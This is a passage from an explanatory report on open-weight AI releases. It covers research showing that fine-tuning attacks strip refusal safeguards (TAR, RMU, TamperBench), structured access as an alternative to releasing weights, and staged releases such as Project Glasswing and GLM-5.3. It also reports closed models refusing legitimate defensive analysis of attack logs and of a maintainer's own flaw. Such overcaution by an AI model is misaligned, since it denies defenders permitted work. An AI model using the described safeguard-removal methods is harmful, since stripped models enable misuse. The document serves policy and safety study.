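| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
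|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Tampering removed the RMU safeguard almost completely, while TAR mostly withstood it. But TAR lowered the model's scores on subjects unrelated to weapons by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for honest users.

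TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also made the model worse at conversation.

### The 2024 re-evaluation

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal response to harmful text into random noise. Henderson was one of the researchers, so the criticism came from people who saw some value in the project.

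In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) repeated the original attacks with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), different training software, a different schedule, a different prompt format or different data. These changes were enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests without a new kind of attack, and an attacker who fails with one seed can try another.

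Qi and colleagues warned that even testing these defences is extremely difficult and "can easily mislead audiences" about how durable they are. They advised researchers to claim protection only against attackers they had precisely described.

Tamirisa and colleagues had tested their safeguard more thoroughly than many, and reported that unfamiliar learning rates and some kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute weakened it. They expected that later work could easily fix these gaps. The re-evaluation makes that look optimistic, because the developer has to anticipate every reasonable combination of settings to stop an attacker who needs only one that works.

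### TamperBench

On 13 October 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that a recent preprint had found no current approach that withstands all tampering attacks, according to a summary by *Media Monitor*. The summary doesn't name the preprint, but it was most likely *TamperBench* by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), a study of 21 open-weight models led from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. The team attacked each model in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful material, and one interfered with its internal signals as it ran. The other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to test whether safeguards could disappear by accident.

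They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, some attacked models looked dangerous even though they had lost most of their abilities. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 percent to 18 percent on the general test when the attack aimed only at compliance.

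For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, though by much less.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. The TAR version did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

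Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences themselves, each on three models. None reliably resisted the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Results were better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that accidentally includes a few bad examples in its own data, but someone trying to remove the safeguards has no reason to limit the training steps or the share of harmful data.

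Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning removed the safeguards about as well. Hossain and colleagues studied only trained refusals, so their results aren't evidence against data filtering.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker continues the same attack for longer. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On one of the Llama models, at the highest learning rate, the defended versions' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

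Some defences worked better than others. One kept a particular model's harmfulness low throughout, and some attacks restored harmful answers only by damaging the model's other abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and think they share a flaw. Each one protects the model against a simulated attacker with limits, such as one who takes only a few training steps or makes only small changes to the weights. The developer has to finish the defence before publishing the weights. The attacker can then examine them and decide how long to train, so the real attack can always be longer than the simulated one, however long the developer made it.

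Work from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the attack's starting point one at a time. In many cases, mostly with models that generate or classify images, the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a new defence and describes it as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

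A more promising approach is to intervene while the model is first learning. *DETER* (2026) combines data filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject during this stage. At every model size in the study, this more than doubled resistance to retraining compared with filtering alone or with RMU. It also makes hiding knowledge harder to distinguish from never teaching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art method, and says the best unlearning methods resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

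### What is missing

That figure of several hundred steps comes from tests by people who didn't invent the defence. Inventors often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, according to Casper and colleagues, who list several reasons why such claims are hard to compare. Researchers use different attacks and measure them differently, for example by steps, tokens, computation or effort. Most test only fine-tuning, although someone with the weights can also cut parts out of a model, compress it, merge it with another or distil it. Defences are also mostly trained against a narrow range of attacks, and a wider range might make them more robust.

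Attackers and defenders also tend to work separately. According to *INSEP* (2026), researchers rarely test a new defence against attacks published the same year. The paper offers a defence against one quick way of removing a model's refusals. It leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main tests because, after 100 steps of fine-tuning, every defence scored within 0.07 of an undefended model.

Developers have rarely tested their own releases this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it as an attacker would.

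Even a reliable count of steps would be a poor measure of the time and money an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues note that several thousand steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether anyone can make safeguards resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier, or whether finding the right training data would slow attackers more than running the training.

### Why partial protection might still help

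A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. If removing it cost $50,000 instead of $50, a ransomware gang could still pay, but a lone amateur probably couldn't, nor could most people acting on impulse. Delaying removal by several months would also give defenders time to prepare. Researchers keep trying to build such safeguards for these reasons, though no existing defence has been shown to raise the cost anywhere near that much.

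The main objection is that only one person has to remove the safeguards. Once that person uploads the stripped copy, everyone else only has to download it. People already share many such copies. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by Casper, reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that were deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

A safeguard that works for an obscure model could fail for a popular one, because more people would want to remove it and only one of them has to succeed and publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people would like an unrestricted copy of a model, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of making and publishing one. Somebody almost certainly will. If a better safeguard cuts each person's chance to 0.01 percent, the chance that anyone publishes a copy falls to about 10 percent. But if 100,000 people want a copy, publication is again almost certain.

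The objection is weaker if the people able to remove a model's safeguards don't want to share the result. A spy agency might prefer to keep its copy to itself. Many hobbyists who upload models without safeguards probably just want a chatbot that refuses less, and would have little reason to spend months restoring its knowledge of dangerous viruses. A developer could therefore protect a few narrow subjects strongly and leave most other refusals easy to remove. Hosting sites could also delete the copies they find, though Casper and colleagues say platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules.

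Safeguards can protect against accidental removal even if they can't stop someone from removing them deliberately. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service, for example, doesn't want the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and won't look for a copy with the safeguards removed.

If developers learned to make refusals permanent, defenders would be unable to remove them too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. An open model with equally strict, permanent refusals would not have helped. This is another reason to expect tamper resistance to be more useful in biology, where few honest users need the most dangerous knowledge, than in hacking.

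## Getting the benefits of openness without releasing the weights

Under structured access, a developer keeps the weights but lets outsiders do some of what they could do with a downloaded model, such as fine-tune it or study its internals. The developer can still ban an account or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

Whether access without the weights is a good substitute depends on why someone wanted the weights. A company that wants a model to write in its house style needs much less than a government that fears the US government will cut off its access.

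### Customisation

With hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and the developer trains a separate copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, on its own servers. The customer then uses the result through the API. The developer can check the examples before training, test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, and monitor its use.

This would satisfy most businesses. It wouldn't help someone who needs to run a model on a phone with no signal, like the one that checks cassava plants, because the model file has to be on the phone. The Māori broadcaster would have to send a foreign company recordings that, under its licence, stay with the communities that made them.

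The checks also fail sometimes. A customer can disguise harmful examples as innocent ones, and Casper and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem. They see this as less of a problem if the developer plans to publish the weights and offers fine-tuning first to learn how people will use them. The developer would then usually leave the training data unrestricted, so attackers would have little reason to disguise it. But a patient attacker could wait for the weights, so the developer would probably learn more about careless misusers than about dangerous ones.

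### Research

A researcher can study a model's internals without having a copy of the model. Suppose she wants to know whether some part of it behaves differently when it gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. She could send her code to the developer's servers, run the model there on a thousand questions, and record the numbers it computes internally. She could then switch off the part she suspects and run the questions again. The developer would need to limit how much data she takes away, since large amounts could help someone reconstruct the weights.

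An outside researcher without the weights mainly lacks the freedom to study the model without asking the developer. The developer could turn away a critic, see what she is working on before she publishes, or retire the model before another team can repeat her experiment. Inspection rights, written into law or a contract, could prevent much of this. An independent body could choose the researchers, and the developer could be required to keep old versions available for several years and give up any veto over publication.

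Strong inspection rights might give researchers more than open weights do now. Researchers could study the most capable model instead of one several months behind it, and could ask about training data, which developers of open models rarely disclose. But an application process favours people with a university post and a respectable proposal over, for example, a student with a strange idea, who can download an open model immediately without anyone's approval.

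### Privacy and secure hardware

A developer can promise not to store a customer's data, or it can let the customer run the model in a part of a cloud company's data centre that the developer can't see into. If a customer won't send data to any outside company, the developer could install the model on secure hardware in the customer's building. Some processors can encrypt the memory a model runs in, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The developer's server sends the key to decrypt the weights only after the processor proves that it is running approved software.

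The more private this arrangement is, the less the developer can monitor. A filter inside the sealed machine could block dangerous requests without showing them to anyone, but it would make the same mistakes as other filters. It might well have blocked the request to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, and nobody at the developer could have seen that the request was legitimate.

Casper and colleagues discuss three technical ways to let people run part or all of a model without handing over usable weights:

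- **Split deployment** puts some of the model's layers on the customer's machine and keeps the rest on a server. The two have to exchange data for every token the model writes. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer spends 50 seconds waiting for the network. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide.
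- **Hardware locking** ties the model to certified machines. It needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford.
- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt requests for it. Existing systems can handle tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

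Casper and colleagues think the last two could be useful only in niche applications. They discuss all three as steps toward open release, not permanent replacements for it.

### Low cost

Structured access makes a model cheap only if someone decides to lower the price or subsidize it. A closed developer can license its model to several competing hosts, like those that serve open models, but it still sets the fee they all pay. Governments could buy access in bulk for schools and hospitals, and developers could give some away. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, according to Chmura. However, Anthropic decides who gets the credits and when they end.

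### Independence and the spread of power

Structured access works because the developer can take the model back. Independence means that the developer can't. No arrangement can fully provide both.

If secure hardware needs a new key from the developer every month, for example, a customer's model stops working when the developer or its government refuses to send one. Removing that requirement makes the customer independent, but it also prevents the developer from withdrawing the model from a customer who turns out to be a criminal.

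An escrow agreement could reduce some of the risk. A trusted third party would hold a copy of the weights and give customers, such as hospitals, access if the developer went bankrupt or discontinued the model. Escrow probably wouldn't have protected foreign users from the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because an American escrow company would have to obey export controls too, and Anthropic might not have been allowed to send the weights to a foreign one.

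Structured access can spread the use of AI much more easily than control over it. A law could require closed developers to serve customers on equal terms, explain their bans and hear appeals, much as many countries regulate electricity companies. That would restrain the developers, but a government would write and enforce the rules. People who mainly fear government control of AI would therefore not accept such a law as a substitute for having a copy of the weights.

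### Project Glasswing

Restricted access can also be temporary. In a staged release, the developer lets a few people use a model first and widens access as it learns more. Vetted access requires people to show who they are and why they need the model. Anthropic and Z.ai both used these methods in 2026 for models that were good at hacking, but had different plans for the weights.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. These were sensible choices if the aim was to protect as many people as possible, because a fix in Apple's or Microsoft's software reaches a great many machines.

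Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after about six weeks, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Those results show where the work slowed down:

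| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for them unchecked. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

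In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but without them outsiders couldn't check most of what the programme had achieved.

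Schneier's point about patches is fair for the open-source results in May, though less so for partners like Mozilla that were fixing their own code. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days that finders customarily wait before making a flaw public. For every flaw it had reported by 22 May, that period was over by 20 August, eight days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. So the head start was long enough for maintainers to write many patches if they had enough people, but users may not have installed them.

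It is also unclear how much of this work required a restricted model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers of its Claude Security product used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

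If Axios is right, access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing made less difference than it might seem, both to people who had it and to people who didn't. Many open-source projects would have benefited more from another programmer.

### Defenders outside the programme

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. That brought the total to around 200. Many hospitals and water companies were still not in the programme, and Chmura expected it to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage without stopping similar abilities from spreading.

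The Chinese security company 360, which was outside the programme, said in June that it had matched Mythos by combining AI models with its own security data and automated tools, though Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick, mentions another defender, an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software.

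Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to help with cases like that by letting security professionals use the company's models without some of the safeguards against hacking. But a volunteer who maintains one small piece of software may not think of herself as a security professional.

Saxe criticized the attention Mythos received for a different reason, arguing that the open GLM-5.2 was the real emergency because criminals could run it privately while Mythos was still out of their reach. By that argument, Glasswing gave defenders a head start against one kind of attacker while others were already using a weaker model.

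Ordinary customers waited about nine weeks for access to Mythos-level ability, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with extra safeguards on 9 June. Attackers who needed a model without effective safeguards had to wait nearly five months for GLM-5.3, unless they bypassed Fable's protections or stole access to Mythos.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai always planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. It delayed their release by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

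Accounts differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as available through Z.ai's API and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month. The most likely explanation is that ordinary customers could soon use the model with its safeguards on, while the partners could test its hacking abilities more fully.

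ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several organisations that had worked with Z.ai on testing, including Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. All the organisations it names are Chinese. They had found the 2,436 vulnerabilities by the time Z.ai announced the model, so those discoveries don't show what the two-week delay achieved.

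KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what it achieved. Z.ai doesn't seem to have published test results from before and after its work on the safeguards. The best available evidence is discouraging, because Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards most of the time. From 28 August, anyone with enough hardware could also run the model without the request screening or the trusted-access programme.

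Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. Maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and users then still had to install the patch.

The delay may matter more as a precedent, because a developer that has accepted a two-week delay may find it easier to accept a longer one next time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. OpenAI had done so in 2025 with its open-weight model, as Özcan and colleagues describe.

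Z.ai also kept some control after publication. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. These companies have so many customers that good safeguards on their services could prevent a lot of casual misuse. But smaller hosts need no review, so a criminal can use one of them instead.

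Once the weights were public, defenders didn't need Z.ai's approval to use GLM-5.3, but many still lacked the hardware to run it. The most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. KIberblick calculates that a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a better, less compressed version. It recommends the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to most teams. In practice, a small company without such a machine could use GLM-5.3 only through a hosting provider, though it had several to choose from.

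### Waiting as a standing rule

Both companies decided separately for each model how long to wait before releasing it. A developer could instead promise to publish the weights of every model once closed models were well ahead of that model and defences had caught up.

The first condition matters because defenders with a much stronger model should be able to find most of the flaws that attackers could find with the older one. Publishing the older model would then help attackers find fewer flaws that defenders had missed. It would also provide the independence that structured access can't, though only with an older model.

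Delaying a release protects people less if a rival publishes a similar model first. If Anthropic had promised to publish Mythos Preview's weights after twelve months, in April 2027, the delay would have done much less to slow attackers after August 2026, when Z.ai published a model that was nearly as good on some attack tests. Customers who wanted to run Mythos Preview on their own machines would still have had to wait about seven more months. AISI found open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so one company's delay probably protects people for about that long.

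The rule would work better if all developers near the frontier followed it. If every developer of open models waited an extra three months, the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models would grow to between seven and ten months, close to what AISI measured for most of 2025. But one company could undo this by releasing its model early, and it would have a strong incentive to, because it would attract users who were waiting for the other developers' models.

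Still, "someone else will publish it anyway" is a good reason not to wait only if someone else can. Kimi K3 was about as capable as GLM-5.3 overall, but in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench it scored only 32.2 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. No open model seems to have matched GLM-5.3 in this area, so Z.ai could have given defenders more time by waiting three months instead of two weeks. How much more depends on how soon Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba would have caught up.

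A rule based on closed models' lead would also let closed developers influence the timetable. If they kept their best models for internal use, outsiders couldn't tell how far ahead they were. Chinese companies might reasonably object to a timetable that depended on their American competitors.

The condition about defences is harder to write down. A practical version would have the developer run its model on widely used software, report the flaws it finds, and publish the weights once maintainers have fixed most of the serious ones. But some hospitals and factories will keep running unpatched machines for years, so a rule that required every machine to be safe would amount to a permanent ban. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the developer publishes the weights even though some systems are still vulnerable.

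For hacking, a final date makes sense because rivals will probably publish something similar soon. Lawfare urges governments to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and a delay gives them a little more time to prepare.

A fixed release date makes much less sense for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Defences against pandemics take years to build, and a better closed model doesn't replace them. The developer could instead publish a version without the dangerous knowledge, using a method like GRAM if it proves reliable for models of that size. Only vetted researchers would have access to the complete version until those defences exist.
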